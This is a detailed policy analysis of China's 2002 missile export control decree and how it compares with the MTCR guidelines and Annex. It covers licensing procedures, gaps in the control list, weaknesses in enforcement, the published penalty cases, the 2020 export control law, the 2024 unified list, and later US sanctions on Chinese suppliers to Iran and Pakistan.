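Suppose a Chinese firm wants to sell gyroscopes to a foreign company that repairs airliners. The firm first registers with the trade ministry as an exporter of missile-related goods. According to Medeiros, a registration lasts three years, and the firm must have no record of government penalties. For each sale, the firm files an application with a copy of the contract, the technical specifications, and end-user and end-use certificates. It also files the buyer's guarantee to use the gyroscopes only for the declared purpose and not to pass them on without the Chinese government's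 consent.

The ministry has 45 working days to approve or refuse an application. It can decide alone or with other departments, including military ones. Officials told Medeiros that they sort applications into approvals, refusals and a grey area. They send grey-area applications to technical experts or other agencies, such as the Foreign Ministry, and may ask a Chinese embassy to look into the buyer. If departments disagree, the case goes to more senior officials, though seldom above the directors-general. Under Article 11, if a sale would significantly affect state security or the public interest, the ministry must refer it to the State Council (China's cabinet) and the Central Military Commission (which commands the armed forces). The time limit then no longer applies.

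After approving an export, the ministry issues a licence and notifies customs in writing, and the firm presents the licence when it ships. If the firm wants to change the goods, it has to hand the licence back and apply again. If the buyer breaks its guarantee, or a risk of proliferation appears, the ministry must suspend or revoke the licence. Liu told reporters that the ministry "may" suspend a licence, but the English text of Article 15 uses "shall".

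The penalties are oddly ranked. A firm that exports without a licence faces prosecution or a fine of one to five times its illegal income. A firm that obtains a licence by fraud is fined at most the amount of its illegal income, even though it has deceived the licensing officials.

Exports of complete missiles fell under the arms rules, which left the decision to the Commission on Science, Technology and Industry for National Defense (COSTIND) and gave the trade ministry no part in it. Only nine companies could export arms. A company submitted a proposal, then the signed contract, which COSTIND was supposed to review within 20 days, and finally a licence application, which took up to ten more days. COSTIND chose whether to ask the Foreign Ministry for an opinion, and it consulted the armed forces if the sale might weaken China's own military capability. It had to send "important" proposals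 to the State Council and the Central Military Commission, but the rules did not define "important".

Medeiros sees a conflict of interest in this arrangement, because COSTIND's job was also to promote the defence industry. The most dangerous goods on the list went first to the agency with the greatest stake in selling them. Referral to higher leaders was a real check, but those leaders also weighed diplomacy and revenue, and COSTIND referred only the sales it judged important enough.

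### The catch-all

Article 16 of the decree requires an exporter to get a licence for an unlisted item if the exporter "knows or should know" that the buyer will use it directly in a programme to develop missiles that can deliver weapons of mass destruction. Article 17 lets the trade ministry impose a temporary control on a particular unlisted item, but only with the approval of the State Council and the Central Military Commission.

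The MTCR did not add its own catch-all until 2003, so China's written rules were ahead of the regime's for about a year, although several MTCR members already had catch-alls in national law.

The Chinese clause depends on what the exporter knows, and it applies only to direct use and only if the Chinese list covers the missile under development. China's 1998 rules on nuclear dual-use goods have none of these limits.

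*Beijing's Missile Controls*, from the Jamestown Foundation, an American think tank, argues that Washington had long accepted the fiction that individual Chinese companies, not the Chinese state, were responsible for missile sales, and that Article 16 of the new rules ended it, perhaps unintentionally. The argument goes too far if it means that Beijing must have approved every later shipment, since firms evade licensing laws everywhere, as Liu pointed out. But the decree did remove one excuse. Before August 2002, a Chinese official could describe a troublesome sale of dual-use parts as legal business that no rule covered. Afterwards, either the sale had a licence, which meant the government had approved it, or it needed one and lacked it, which meant the government could prosecute the seller.

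### The decree beside the MTCR guidelines

The MTCR guidelines in force in August 2002 dated from January 1993. The table's entry on trading range for payload comes from the introduction to the MTCR Annex, and the other entries come from the guidelines.

| Matter | MTCR | Decree 361 |
|---|---|---|
| Large missiles and their major subsystems | Strong presumption of denial, whatever the purpose | Licence under the arms rules, with no presumption either way |
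| Factories for making them | No exports | Licence |
| Who gives assurances | The buyer's government | The buyer; for arms, documents from the buyer's country |
| What the buyer's side promises | Stated use only; no modifying or copying without consent; no passing on of the items, copies or derivatives | Declared use only; no passing on of the items |
| Factors to weigh | Five, including the buyer's missile and space programmes | None in the decree |
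| Trading range for payload | Governments take it into account | No provision |
| Unlisted parts | No rule until 2003 | Licence, if the exporter knows or should know of the missile use |
| Changes to the list | Members decide by consensus | Chinese ministries propose, State Council and Central Military Commission approve |

The decree leaves out the MTCR's strong presumption of denial. Article 3 commits the state to "strict control" of missile exports, a statement of purpose that gives officials no default answer. When a reporter at Liu's briefing said that Washington wanted an outright ban on exporting some of the items, Liu replied that every country judged case by case and that "No item contained in the MTCR is prohibited." He was right that the MTCR is mainly a licensing system, but its guidelines did prohibit exporting production facilities for large missiles "until further notice".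 He also left out the presumption of denial, which makes a member's case-by-case review of a large missile very different from an ordinary one.

China did have rules for refusing exports at the time, in its 1994 and 2000 promises to the United States. Chinese officials could apply these promises when reviewing applications. But the promises did not bind them under Chinese law, and a firm that read only the decree would not have learned of them.

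The two texts are closer on who judges the risk of proliferation than the rest of the table suggests. Under the guidelines each government makes its own export decisions, and in China the government also decided. But China had no obligation to look at other governments' decisions. The factors its officials weighed came later, in standards that Medeiros dates to late 2003. They included China's international obligations, its security and foreign policy interests, the situation in the buyer's region, any UN sanctions, and the buyer's work on weapons of mass destruction. Unlike the MTCR's five factors, they did not list the buyer's missile and space programmes separately. Officials could consider such programmes under the other headings, but they did not have to start with them.

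The difference in assurances could matter more than it appears to, because a buyer could fully keep the promise in Article 6 and still take a Chinese component apart, copy it and sell the copies to a third country. Under the guidelines, the buyer's government would have had to promise not to copy the item without consent, and the promise on resale would have covered any copies.

The missing provision on range and payload is relevant to the old dispute over the M-11. China had accepted the "inherent capability" test in 1994, but the 2002 list does not tell officials to apply it. The list's first entry covers missiles that "can be used to deliver" 500 kg to 300 km. An official could read that wording as including the test, or could go by the maker's advertised range and payload, as China had done with the M-11.

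The decree's articles and the Foreign Ministry's statement on them do not mention the MTCR. In the statement, which the Acronym Institute's *China Missile Export Regulations, August 25* reproduces, the ministry credits "other countries' experiences" and calls for a non-proliferation regime based on universal participation. Liu was franker at his briefing, saying that China had drawn heavily on international experience, including the MTCR. The Danish research institute DIIS describes the 2002 rules as a mirror of the MTCR's guidelines and annex. This overstates how closely the rules follow the guidelines but is much more accurate for the control list.

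### The list beside the Annex

The fullest comparison uses the Annex of 11 June 1996. The members kept amending it, including changes agreed in September 2001, so a small difference in a number could mean that China's drafters used another edition.

The Chinese drafters clearly worked from the Missile Technology Control Regime's Annex. China's definition of production equipment lists the same tools in the same order. Both lists cover propellant mixers of 110 litres or more, and hot presses with a chamber at least 254 mm (ten inches) across. The Annex covers radar nose cones that withstand a heat shock of 100 calories per square centimetre, and the Chinese list gives the same threshold in joules, as 418.

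Liu conceded that China's list arranged goods differently from the MTCR's "for the sake of easy administration", included items the MTCR did not, and left out a very limited number of MTCR items. The Annex's Category I has two entries, for complete missiles and major subsystems. China's Part I has 19 because it also includes stealth coatings, the trucks that carry and launch missiles, flight controls and motor cases, which the Annex puts in Category II. A Chinese exporter of stealth paint therefore faced the same arms procedure as an exporter of missiles. Under the MTCR, a member would have given the export an ordinary case-by-case review unless it believed the buyer wanted the paint for a weapon of mass destruction.

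The thresholds differ in both directions:

| Item | MTCR Annex, June 1996 | Chinese list, August 2002 | Chinese entry is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete rockets and drones, 500 kg to 300 km | Listed | Listed | The same |
| Rockets and drones that reach 300 km with less than 500 kg | Listed in Category II | Absent | Narrower |
| Solid-fuel rocket motors | Total impulse of 1.1 million newton-seconds or more | The same figure | The same |
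| Liquid-fuel rocket engines | Total impulse of 1.1 million newton-seconds or more | Storable propellants only, thrust of 90 kN or more | Mostly narrower |
| Guidance sets | Error of 3.33% of range or less | Error of 10 km or less for a ballistic missile with a 300 km range | Narrower as worded |
| Vibration test systems | Force of 50 kN or more | 100 kN or more | Narrower |
| Wind tunnels | Mach 0.9 and above | Mach 1.4 to 15, except teaching tunnels and small ones | Narrower |
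| Gravity meters | Accurate to 0.7 milligal or better | Accurate to 1 milligal or better | Wider |
| Metal fuel powders | Beryllium, boron, magnesium, zirconium | No beryllium; adds titanium, uranium, tungsten, zinc, cerium | Mixed |

Some of these changes look like drafting accidents. The Annex gives a guidance error of 10 km at a range of 300 km as an example of its 3.33 per cent rule. China's drafters kept the example but dropped the rule, so the entry gives no figure for a 1,000 km missile, where the Annex would put the threshold at 33 km.

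The engine entry has larger consequences. Total impulse is thrust multiplied by burning time, so an engine that produces 50 kN for 30 seconds delivers 1.5 million newton-seconds. That puts it in the Annex's Category I, but its thrust is well below China's 90 kN threshold. Upper-stage engines are the most likely to fall outside China's entry, because they fire after the first stage has lifted the rocket and can burn for a long time at low thrust. China's list would still cover the engine if a firm sold it as part of a complete stage, because stages have their own entry.

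Several omissions concern solid-fuel motors. The Annex lists 17 additives that bind, cure, stabilise or speed up solid propellant, and none of them are on the Chinese list. The Chinese list also lacks the high-strength maraging steel used in motor cases, the flow-forming machines that shape the cases, and the powerful X-ray machines that can find cracks in the finished fuel. It does include the basic ingredients, the mixers and the winding machines. China's nuclear dual-use list, copied whole from the NSG, probably covered some of the missing metals and machines, because they are also used to build centrifuges.

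China's list adds items that the 1996 Annex does not name, such as mixed-amine rocket fuel and a titanium-stabilised stainless steel. Later editions of the Annex have a nearly identical steel entry, so China's drafters had probably seen a newer text for at least that part. The Chinese list is also wider wherever it omits technical limits. The Annex covers small jet engines above a set thrust and below a set fuel consumption, while China's entry covers engines that are "small and fuel efficient" and leaves an official to decide what that means. Such an entry can cover more goods than a precise one, but exporters cannot tell from it whether they need a licence.

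Liu gave three reasons for the omissions: China did not have the items, they had never come up, or "our experts do not know exactly what they are." These reasons may explain the omission of an obscure propellant additive, but not of the lighter missiles and drones, which China's industry was well able to make.

After the regime's members widened its aim to cover chemical and biological payloads, which can be much lighter than a crude nuclear warhead, the Annex included rockets with a 300 km range whatever their payload. GAO's *Export Controls*, a 1995 report by the auditors of the US Congress, noted that China had taken on more stringent requirements but still rejected the revised guidelines and annex. The list China published in 2002 included only the older threshold, which depended on payload as well as range.

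The omission left a smaller gap in practice than it might seem, because a military missile of any size still needed a licence as an arms export. The gap remained for civilian rockets and drones, for parts of smaller missiles, and for the catch-all in Article 16, which applies only if the buyer is developing a missile that the Chinese list covers. Under that article, an exporter who knew that his unlisted parts were going into a missile with a 400 km range and a 300 kg chemical warhead would not have had to apply for a licence.

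According to DIIS, the MTCR's representatives were largely satisfied with China's lists in the talks that began in 2004, the year China's application to join failed.

### Ammonium perchlorate and a gyroscope

Ammonium perchlorate is a salt that supplies the oxygen in most modern solid rocket fuel. Manufacturers mix its grains with powdered aluminium and a rubbery binder, and grain size affects how fast the fuel burns. The 1996 Annex lists it without any limit, so a member must license every shipment.

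The Chinese list covers ammonium perchlorate only when its particles are smaller than 500 micrometres (the English text says "500 mm", which is plainly a slip). A Chinese firm could therefore sell coarser crystals without a licence, and the buyer could grind them down. But grinding takes a fluid energy mill, which the Chinese list and the Annex both control, so the buyer would have to own one already or find one elsewhere.

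If the grains are fine enough, the shipment needs a licence under both systems. An MTCR member would review it as a Category II item, and would need assurances from the buyer's government if it could contribute to a missile that delivers weapons of mass destruction. China's trade ministry would review a civilian order on the basis of the buyer's own guarantee. If the grains are too coarse, China can control the sale only through its catch-all provision, which depends on what the exporter knows or should know.

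The Chinese list compares better with the regime's on gyroscopes, which sense rotation and let a missile or drone keep track of its heading without outside signals. Every gyroscope drifts, meaning it slowly indicates a turn that has not happened. Both lists cover gyroscopes with a rated drift stability of less than 0.5 degrees an hour.

If a vehicle's heading error grows at a constant rate ω, a vehicle flying at speed v will be about ½ωvt² off course after time t. Half a degree an hour is about 2.4 × 10⁻⁶ radians a second. A drone that flies 300 km at 250 metres a second is in the air for 1,200 seconds, so without correction it would miss by roughly 440 metres. That accuracy is poor for hitting a building but good enough for a warhead that destroys a city district.

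China copied the drift figure exactly but left out the Annex's second test, which covers any gyroscope whose maker specifies that it works above 100 g (100 times the acceleration of gravity), however much it drifts. The Annex therefore covers a gyroscope that drifts one degree an hour and is specified to work at 150 g, but the Chinese list does not. China's rules were stricter, however, for the firm selling to the airliner repair company, because the Annex lets members export gyroscopes as replacement parts for manned aircraft, in suitable quantities, and the Chinese list has no such exemption.

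### Who keeps the list up to date

The decree does not link the Chinese list to the Annex. When the MTCR's members change an entry in the Annex, the Chinese list stays the same until the trade ministry and other departments draft an amendment under Article 23 and the State Council and the Central Military Commission approve it. A formal adherent accepts later changes to the Annex in advance, whereas China kept the right to decide on each one.

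Chinese ministries did revise some lists. They changed the nuclear rules in 2001 and reissued the nuclear list in 2003 with customs codes, so that border officers could match entries to declarations. In 2004 the trade ministry and customs issued a joint catalogue of sensitive goods that need a licence, which gave them another way to keep the entries current. The missile decree itself seems not to have changed. China Daily's *Regulations on Export Control of Missiles and Missile-related Items and Technologies* (2015) reprinted it thirteen years later, and the introduction and definitions of the control list matched the earlier English text. A newspaper's reprint is weak evidence of which version customs officers were using, but an exporter who relied on it would have been reading rules from 2002, written nine years before China began to sell its armed drones widely abroad.

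## Could China enforce the rules it had copied?

By the end of 2003, Chinese exporters could look up most of the sensitive goods on a published list, and the officials reviewing their applications had written standards to apply. Medeiros divides the remaining work into implementation and enforcement. Implementation means getting ministries to review applications together and getting firms to understand that they must apply. Enforcement means monitoring what firms ship, catching violations and punishing them. In 2005 he judged that China had come much further with implementation and called enforcement "by far the weakest link" in the system.

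A foreign government that reads only China's control lists will not see weaknesses in enforcement. *Making the System Work* (Bulkeley 2004) assessed ten elements of the Chinese system a year after the missile decree: licensing, control lists, cooperation between agencies, customs authority, adherence to the regimes, the catch-all clause, information gathering and sharing, verification, training, and penalties. Most of these need trained people and money. Legislation is also only one of five areas in the 2023/2024 Peddling Peril Index (Albright, Burkhard and Faragasso), which ranks about 200 countries' trade controls. Two others are the ability to detect sensitive trade and the adequacy of enforcement.

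### Ten officials and half a million exporters

Chinese officials did real work to implement the controls between 2002 and 2005. The trade ministry could call on some 240 technical specialists to judge whether an item was dangerous. It shared a computer network with the office for the Chemical Weapons Convention, so both could read the same application. It held its first nationwide seminar on the controls in February 2003, and in 2004 it opened two websites with the regulations, lists and application forms. One large state-owned firm told Medeiros that it had begun auditing its export contracts and training its managers outside Beijing.

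The ministry division that handled the licences had eight to ten employees. Many were recent graduates with little experience of export controls and, Medeiros found, little interest in them. The staff reviewed applications, registered exporters, taught the rules to provincial officials and factory managers, and took part in investigations. The corresponding bureau of the U.S. Department of Commerce employed a few hundred people.

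Ten licensing officials could get to know the 150 to 200 companies that the ministry had registered to export sensitive goods, but they could hardly monitor the rest. Some 400,000 to 500,000 Chinese entities had the right to trade abroad, at least 40,000 for each official. A firm that had never heard of the rules, or meant to break them, was likely to be unregistered.

As of 2004 the ministry also lacked a computer database of past licences, refusals and foreign buyers, though it had started to build one. If it refused one Chinese firm's application and the buyer then placed the order with a second Chinese firm, an official had to remember the buyer's name or find it in the files. This made it harder for the ministry to spot buyers it had already refused, which MTCR members help one another do by sharing refusal notices.

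Officials had few good ways to check a buyer. They could ask a Chinese embassy to verify how a customer was using the goods, but they seldom did. Sometimes they asked the exporter to vouch for the customer's certificate, which left the check to the party that wanted the sale. At other times they asked the buyer's government, whose assurance was worth little if the buyer was, for example, an Iranian factory working for Iran's missile programme.

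About 46,000 customs officers handled border checks, and they spent most of their effort on stopping smuggling, a priority of the national leadership. Few of them knew the export control rules or could recognise controlled goods. Chinese officials and analysts also described corruption as a lasting problem. Equipment varied widely between ports. Shanghai had modern detection equipment, but the inspection station at Dandong, on the border with North Korea, had no X-ray machines, and officers searched vehicles by hand in a small yard.

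China had begun adding eight-digit customs codes to its control lists, partly to make up for this lack of expertise. Medeiros reports that about 35 per cent of controlled goods and technologies had a code by the summer of 2004, and elsewhere cites customs officials who put the share at 30 per cent. Either way, officers had to rely on their own knowledge for about two-thirds of the list.

The codes that did exist were often too broad. Some covered both controlled and uncontrolled goods, so foreign companies in China applied for licences for products that were on no control list. Officials were considering codes of ten or twelve digits to fix this. Longer codes would have spared honest firms some paperwork, but they would still have depended on exporters describing their goods truthfully.

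### The chemical bound for North Korea

In the summer of 2003, American intelligence learned that a Chinese shipment of tributyl phosphate was about to go to North Korea and told Beijing, and the Chinese authorities stopped it. Tributyl phosphate is an industrial solvent that reprocessing plants use to extract weapons-usable plutonium from spent reactor fuel. Secretary of State Colin Powell made the seizure public in a speech that November.

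The Chinese government then set up a rapid-response team from the trade and foreign ministries, customs, the police and the commission that oversaw the defence industry. The Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2004), at the Monterey Institute in California, noted that Chinese officials often mentioned this mechanism but had not explained exactly what it was.

The seizure is good evidence that Chinese agencies could act quickly on a tip, but it is no evidence that they could have found the shipment themselves. Medeiros found that many of China's interceptions had relied on intelligence from the United States, Britain and perhaps Israel. He thought Chinese agencies had probably also started cases from their own information, but he knew of none.

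Because China was not a member of the MTCR, it did not receive members' notices of refused sales. Tip-offs from foreign embassies were a partial substitute. Foreign governments chose which cases to pass on, and they had reason to withhold some, since each tip reveals something about what their intelligence services can see. The ministry was unlikely to learn of violations that foreign services missed or kept to themselves.

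### The published cases

Beijing announced its first penalties under the new rules in May 2004. *From Proliferator to Model Citizen* (Lieggi 2010) describes four later cases that Beijing had made public by 2009. Its accounts of three of them come from interviews with Chinese officials who knew the details. The table lists all five announcements.

| Announced | Goods | Likely destination | Source of the lead | Published penalty |
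|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2004 | Missile-related items, from two firms | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | "Millions of yuan" |
| May 2006 | 10 tonnes of sodium cyanide, stopped in 2004 | North Korea | Apparently American intelligence | 50,000 yuan |
| September 2006 | 2 tonnes of potassium bifluoride | Iran | U.S. embassy | 10,000 yuan, later a two-year ban on exporting sensitive goods |
| March 2008 | Glass-lined chemical equipment, already shipped | Iran | U.S. embassy | 450,000 yuan |
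| July 2009 | 65 kg of vanadium, hidden in fruit boxes | North Korea | Customs' own risk assessment | None by 2010 |

Both chemical shipments carried false labels. Gold mines use sodium cyanide, which is also a starting material for the poison gas hydrogen cyanide. The Jilin company that tried to export it declared a different chemical, and customs officers found out only by sending samples to a laboratory. Makers of the nerve agent sarin use potassium bifluoride, which a Shanghai firm had labelled as an uncontrolled compound with a similar name. Checking customs codes would not have caught either shipment, because neither declaration listed anything that needed a licence.

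The glass-lined equipment came from Zibo Chemet, a private company in Shandong. Such equipment can hold corrosive chemicals, including those used to make weapons. Washington had sanctioned the company twice in 2004, according to the Center for Nonproliferation Studies, and four times in all for trade with Iran. Even so, China imposed the penalty only after the U.S. embassy had supplied the company's name, the shipping date and a description of the goods.

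The vanadium seizure is the best sign of improvement. Vanadium is used to harden steel for missiles and other products. Customs found it at Dandong, the crossing that had lacked X-ray machines five years earlier, and credited its analysis of risky shipments. That explanation comes from the agency itself, and officers also had reason to search that border more closely than others because the Security Council had recently tightened its sanctions on North Korea.

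The size of the 2004 fines is uncertain. Medeiros writes that the two firms paid "millions of renminbi (thousands of U.S. dollars)", but these amounts cannot both be right. At the time, a dollar was worth about 8.3 yuan, so "millions" must mean at least a few hundred thousand dollars. *2 firms fined for violating missile rules* (China Daily, 2004), which carries the official news agency's report of the ministry's announcement, also gives "millions of yuan", so the dollar figure is probably a mistake. The ministry disclosed the firms' home provinces, Jiangsu and Shandong, but not their names or the exact amounts.

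This also explains why Lieggi can call Zibo Chemet's fine of 450,000 yuan (about $60,000) the most substantial publicised one. It was the largest with a published exact figure. The others were small enough for a firm to treat as a business expense. The Jilin company still did not pay its 50,000 yuan in full, and the authorities confiscated the housing ownership certificates of the people responsible.

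Export bans were a heavier penalty than fines. After the customs service's anti-smuggling bureau fined the Shanghai firm 10,000 yuan, the trade ministry brought a separate case because it considered the violation flagrant. That case ended in the two-year ban on sensitive exports after a year of proceedings and appeals. Zibo Chemet seems to have avoided a ban by working with the ministry on an internal compliance programme, a system for checking its own exports.

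Chinese officials told Lieggi that the published cases were only part of the total. They said that between five and twenty investigations were under way at any time, depending on the year. One official confirmed that two people had received prison sentences of eight to nine years. Another said the government had punished a company in 2008 for trying to export nuclear-related graphite, apparently to North Korea. Lieggi suspects that Beijing kept that case quiet because China was then taking part in talks on North Korea's nuclear programme.

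Officials said they kept this secret because they did not want to damage firms that had broken the rules by accident or expose them to American sanctions. They also said they did not want Iran to learn that some of its companies received extra scrutiny, because China's stated policy was to treat all countries equally. These motives are believable, but the secrecy weakened enforcement because punishments that nobody heard about deterred only the firms that received them. It also left foreign governments with no way to confirm the officials' numbers.

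### Why enforcement stayed weak

The officials who could refuse an export licence worked for the trade ministry, whose main job was to increase trade. In 2004 China's leaders were urging companies to expand abroad, and the ministry was supposed to help those companies. Medeiros also reports that ministry officials asked at international meetings how they could earn money from administering export controls, which suggests that their divisions had to raise funds.

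The conflict of interest was real, but the U.S. Department of Commerce has the same two duties, as Medeiros acknowledges. Unlike Commerce, the Chinese officials had little to counter the pressure to export. They had a tiny staff and no experienced investigators, and their ministry's senior officials did not treat non-proliferation as a priority. When they did investigate, they tended to accept a company's explanation of who its customer was without pressing further.

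Large state-owned companies were harder to control. Some had the same rank as a government ministry, so a division of the trade ministry could not easily demand their export records. Beijing often defended them in public. In May 2003 the United States imposed a two-year ban on trade with NORINCO, the state arms manufacturer, over missile cooperation with Iran. Fox News' *U.S. Places Sanctions on China, Iran for Missile Cooperation* quotes a State Department spokeswoman as saying that China's performance was improving but problems remained in enforcement. According to the Arms Control Association, a Chinese spokeswoman answered that China had "strictly and effectively implemented" its new rules and that NORINCO had done nothing wrong.

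The three companies that China named between 2006 and 2008 were all private. Lieggi concluded that the authorities were unable or unwilling to control large, politically connected state firms. NORINCO did change its conduct after the United States sanctioned it eight times between 2002 and 2005. It asked the Chinese ministries what it needed to improve, brought in outside experts to train its staff, and by 2008 had won praise from American officials. The pressure on NORINCO came mainly from Washington, which could threaten its access to the American market.

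China's top leaders could overrule the arms exporters when they chose to. *Bridging the gap* (Huang, 2012) describes how they cancelled an arms deal with Zimbabwe in 2008 after an internal dispute over the shipment. But they could settle only the few disputes that reached them, and a violation as small as a mislabelled drum of chemicals never would.

China's export controls still had a weak legal basis in 2010, resting on a general Foreign Trade Law with no overarching export control statute. Prosecutors could bring criminal charges only if a case amounted to smuggling or seriously affected state security, so the authorities treated most violations as civil offences and imposed administrative fines.

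Medeiros could not tell how much of the weak enforcement was due to a lack of resources and how much to a lack of political will, though he took the shortage of money and qualified staff as a sign that leaders were not serious. Later evidence strengthens that interpretation. Lieggi found that the licensing staff still numbered eight to ten in 2010, although China's exports had roughly doubled since 2004. The ministries had meanwhile built the shared databases of licences, exporters and past shipments that Medeiros had found missing, so the government could also have hired fifty more officials.

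Huang attributes the MTCR members' refusal to admit China to their doubts that it would or could enforce its own laws, and he reports that Chinese policy specialists acknowledged the enforcement problem in private. The specialists were also frustrated that China's application had achieved nothing, and they saw little to gain from then approaching the Wassenaar Arrangement. The hope of membership therefore gave Beijing only a weak incentive to spend more on enforcement.

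### The 2020 law and the 2024 list

Chinese officials were already discussing a separate export control law in 2005, and in 2010 they told Lieggi that they were drafting one. The legislature passed the law in October 2020, and it took effect that December. It brought nuclear, military and dual-use exports under one statute.

The 2020 law raised the penalties sharply. Article 34 sets the fine for exporting without a licence at five to ten times the value of the illegal sale, whereas fines under the missile decree started at the amount of the firm's illegal income. For sales worth less than 500,000 yuan, the fine is 500,000 to 5 million yuan, and even the lowest is higher than the one Zibo Chemet paid. Heavier fines should make firms more careful, but the effect depends on how likely they are to be caught, and the law could not by itself improve customs inspections.

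New regulations on dual-use exports took effect on 1 December 2024, replacing the missile decree of 2002 and its counterparts for nuclear and biological dual-use goods. A unified control list came into force the same day, so exporters no longer have to search several documents written at different times. The list sorts about 700 entries into ten industrial fields, with codes similar to those in the European Union's list.

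Foreign governments had been waiting for a broader list for some time. In 2012 Huang found that China's rules still covered only parts of Wassenaar's dual-use list. Officials then expected to publish a new dual-use list by the end of that year. The list published in 2024 mainly reorganised existing controls and did not change which goods needed a licence. It therefore matches the regimes' lists about as well as the older Chinese lists did, closely on nuclear goods and much more loosely on general dual-use technology. It also includes minerals such as gallium and germanium, which China had begun to restrict in 2023 for its own reasons.

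### Capacity or will

China's recent controls on minerals and on named American companies suggest that its officials can run a strict licensing system when the leadership wants one. *Chained to China* (2025), a report to the US Congress by the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, concluded that the restrictions on gallium, germanium and rare-earth magnets between 2023 and 2025 showed both "ability and willingness" to exploit China's hold on supply chains. A review of 2025 on the legal website Mondaq describes wider controls on rare earths, some of which applied outside China. *Reining in the Export Control Arms Race*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, treats the American and Chinese measures of that year as bargaining chips, and notes that in June 2025 China agreed to issue rare-earth licences in exchange for relief from American controls. On 22 June 2026 the trade ministry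 used the 2020 law and the 2024 regulations to ban dual-use exports to ten American companies. According to Arnold & Porter's *China Imposes Export Control and Government Procurement Restrictions on Designated U.S. Companies* (2026), the ban also forbids anyone in any country to supply them with dual-use items of Chinese origin. But these measures are a poor test of enforcement, because officials can hold back rare earths simply by not approving applications, and most of the American companies were in defence-related industries that already traded little with China. Catching mislabelled goods requires an officer with a reason to open the container. For the ten tonnes of sodium cyanide caught in 2004, that reason apparently came from American intelligence.

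## Did the sensitive exports stop?

Some did. The Congressional Research Service's *China* (2026), a short paper for the US Congress by Paul Kerr, summarises reports from American officials that the Chinese government is no longer directly involved in spreading nuclear weapons technology or transferring complete missile systems. The officials also report that Chinese companies and individuals still sell parts and materials to foreign weapons programmes, above all those of Iran and North Korea.

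The end of state sales is a large change. In 1983 American intelligence estimated that China had been exporting nuclear materials without international inspection since 1981, "mainly to earn hard currency". According to the United States, China significantly cut its nuclear and missile transfers during the 1990s. Its 2002 missile control list came too late to cause the initial drop, but may have helped sustain it.

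Much depends on the word "direct", which covers a government that sells a missile but not one that leaves a known private dealer alone. Vann Van Diepen, a former State Department official, told Politico in 2017 that China had never put enough effort into stopping such dealers, and that after 20 years of this "it becomes a choice".

### What the State Department has put in writing

The State Department sends Congress a yearly report on whether other countries keep their arms control promises. The wording on Chinese missile exports has changed a good deal:

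| Edition | Year covered | Statement on Chinese missile-related exports |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 2018 | "Chinese entities" kept supplying MTCR-controlled items to missile programmes, including those of Iran, North Korea, Syria and Pakistan |
| 2022 | 2021 | China failed to adhere to its November 2000 commitment; Washington sanctioned three Chinese entities |
| 2023 | 2022 | Washington raised "a number of cases" with Beijing, and most "remain unresolved" |
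| 2024 and 2025 | 2023 and 2024 | Nothing |

The State Department's *Adherence to and Compliance with Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Disarmament Agreements* (2025) uses "violation" only for binding treaties. For political promises, such as China's pledge of November 2000, it uses "adherence" instead. It also distinguishes a finding from a "concern", which means that officials have reason for suspicion but have not reached a conclusion. By these definitions, the 2022 statement was a finding, the stronger of the two.

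The published evidence for it was thin. Hernández and Quinn (2022) noted in *U.S. Cites Arms Control Compliance Concerns* that the department mentioned the three sanctioned entities without giving more details. The reasoning is also debatable. The pledge ruled out Chinese help with such missiles, and a private firm's shipment is not obviously government help. But the pledge also covered licensing, and a government that lets unlicensed goods through has arguably broken that part.

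The trade may have continued even though the last two editions do not mention it. The missile chapter of the 2025 edition describes the MTCR in two paragraphs and assesses no country, and according to the introduction, some findings may appear only in secret annexes. In a different report, the State Department wrote that Chinese firms and individuals worked in both 2023 and 2024 to supply missile and other weapons programmes, including those of North Korea, Iran and Pakistan. In April 2026 it said that entities in China were Iran's primary source for a range of goods used in its ballistic missile programme.

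Outside readers can rarely check these statements. The Federation of American Scientists' *The State Department's Compliance Report Plays the Blame Game* criticised an edition from the first Trump administration for offering little evidence. Beijing could answer many of the accusations by publishing how many export licences it grants and refuses, but it does not.

### Sanctions as evidence

Sanctions announcements are more informative than the yearly reports because they name firms and often goods. In 2023 and 2024 the United States penalised Chinese suppliers to Pakistan's ballistic missile programme three times, once over equipment for testing large rocket motors. In February 2025 it sanctioned six Chinese entities over components for Iran's missiles, and in May another six for helping Iran make critical missile materials domestically.

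The pattern continued after the United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026. *Enabling Iran* (2026), a U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission timeline that runs to the end of August, records that in May the Treasury sanctioned the Chinese company Hitex Insulation for supplying carbon fibre and other aerospace materials to the force that runs Iran's missiles. In June the Treasury sanctioned nine people and companies in China and Hong Kong for moving money and buying weapons for Iran's military. On 24 August it acted against a network it accused of using front companies to hide Iranian buyers of technology for nuclear research and missiles.

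Blacklist totals are a poor measure of missile exports. According to the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *China-Iran Fact Sheet* (2026), 366 entities in China and Hong Kong were on the Treasury's blacklist under Iran-related programmes by November 2025. Those programmes also cover oil and banking, and several of the 2026 rounds of sanctions targeted only refineries, oil traders or money changers.

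The number of American sanctions also depends on American politics, so its rises and falls should not be read as changes in Chinese behaviour. *Exploring the Changing Role of Chinese Entities in WMD Proliferation* (Salisbury and Jones, 2016) charts American non-proliferation sanctions on mainland Chinese entities from 1990 to 2014. The Clinton administration used sanctions reluctantly and preferred private protests. John Bolton, who ran arms control at the State Department from 2001 to 2005, said that sanctions had increased by "about 400 percent" within three years. His successors used them less.

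Beijing rejects American sanctions on Chinese companies altogether. Its foreign ministry called the sanctions of 1997 "totally groundless" and said in 2006 that they made dialogue with Washington useless. In May 2026 the trade ministry went further and ordered people and companies in China not to comply with American sanctions on five Chinese firms over Iranian oil. In August the foreign ministry objected that American sanctions had no basis in international law and no approval from the Security Council. Two Chinese complaints have more substance. Chinese officials have said that the information Washington hands over is limited and would not stand up as legal evidence. The other complaint is that the companies have often broken no Chinese law, which Salisbury and Jones accept.

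In 2026 there were also reports of planned sales of complete weapons to Iran. Shortly before the war, anonymous sources described a nearly finished deal for China to sell Iran anti-ship cruise missiles, which the foreign ministry denied. In July Reuters reported that Iran expected 300 to 400 Chinese shoulder-fired anti-aircraft launchers within weeks, through a Hong Kong intermediary. Shoulder-fired missiles have far too short a range to fall under the MTCR, but a sale of cruise missiles by a Chinese state company would undercut the finding that Beijing had stopped supplying complete systems. President Trump wrote that Xi Jinping had promised him not to arm Iran, and that the promise covered Chinese companies, but his defence secretary told Congress that China was enabling Iran.

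### Why the state firms dropped out

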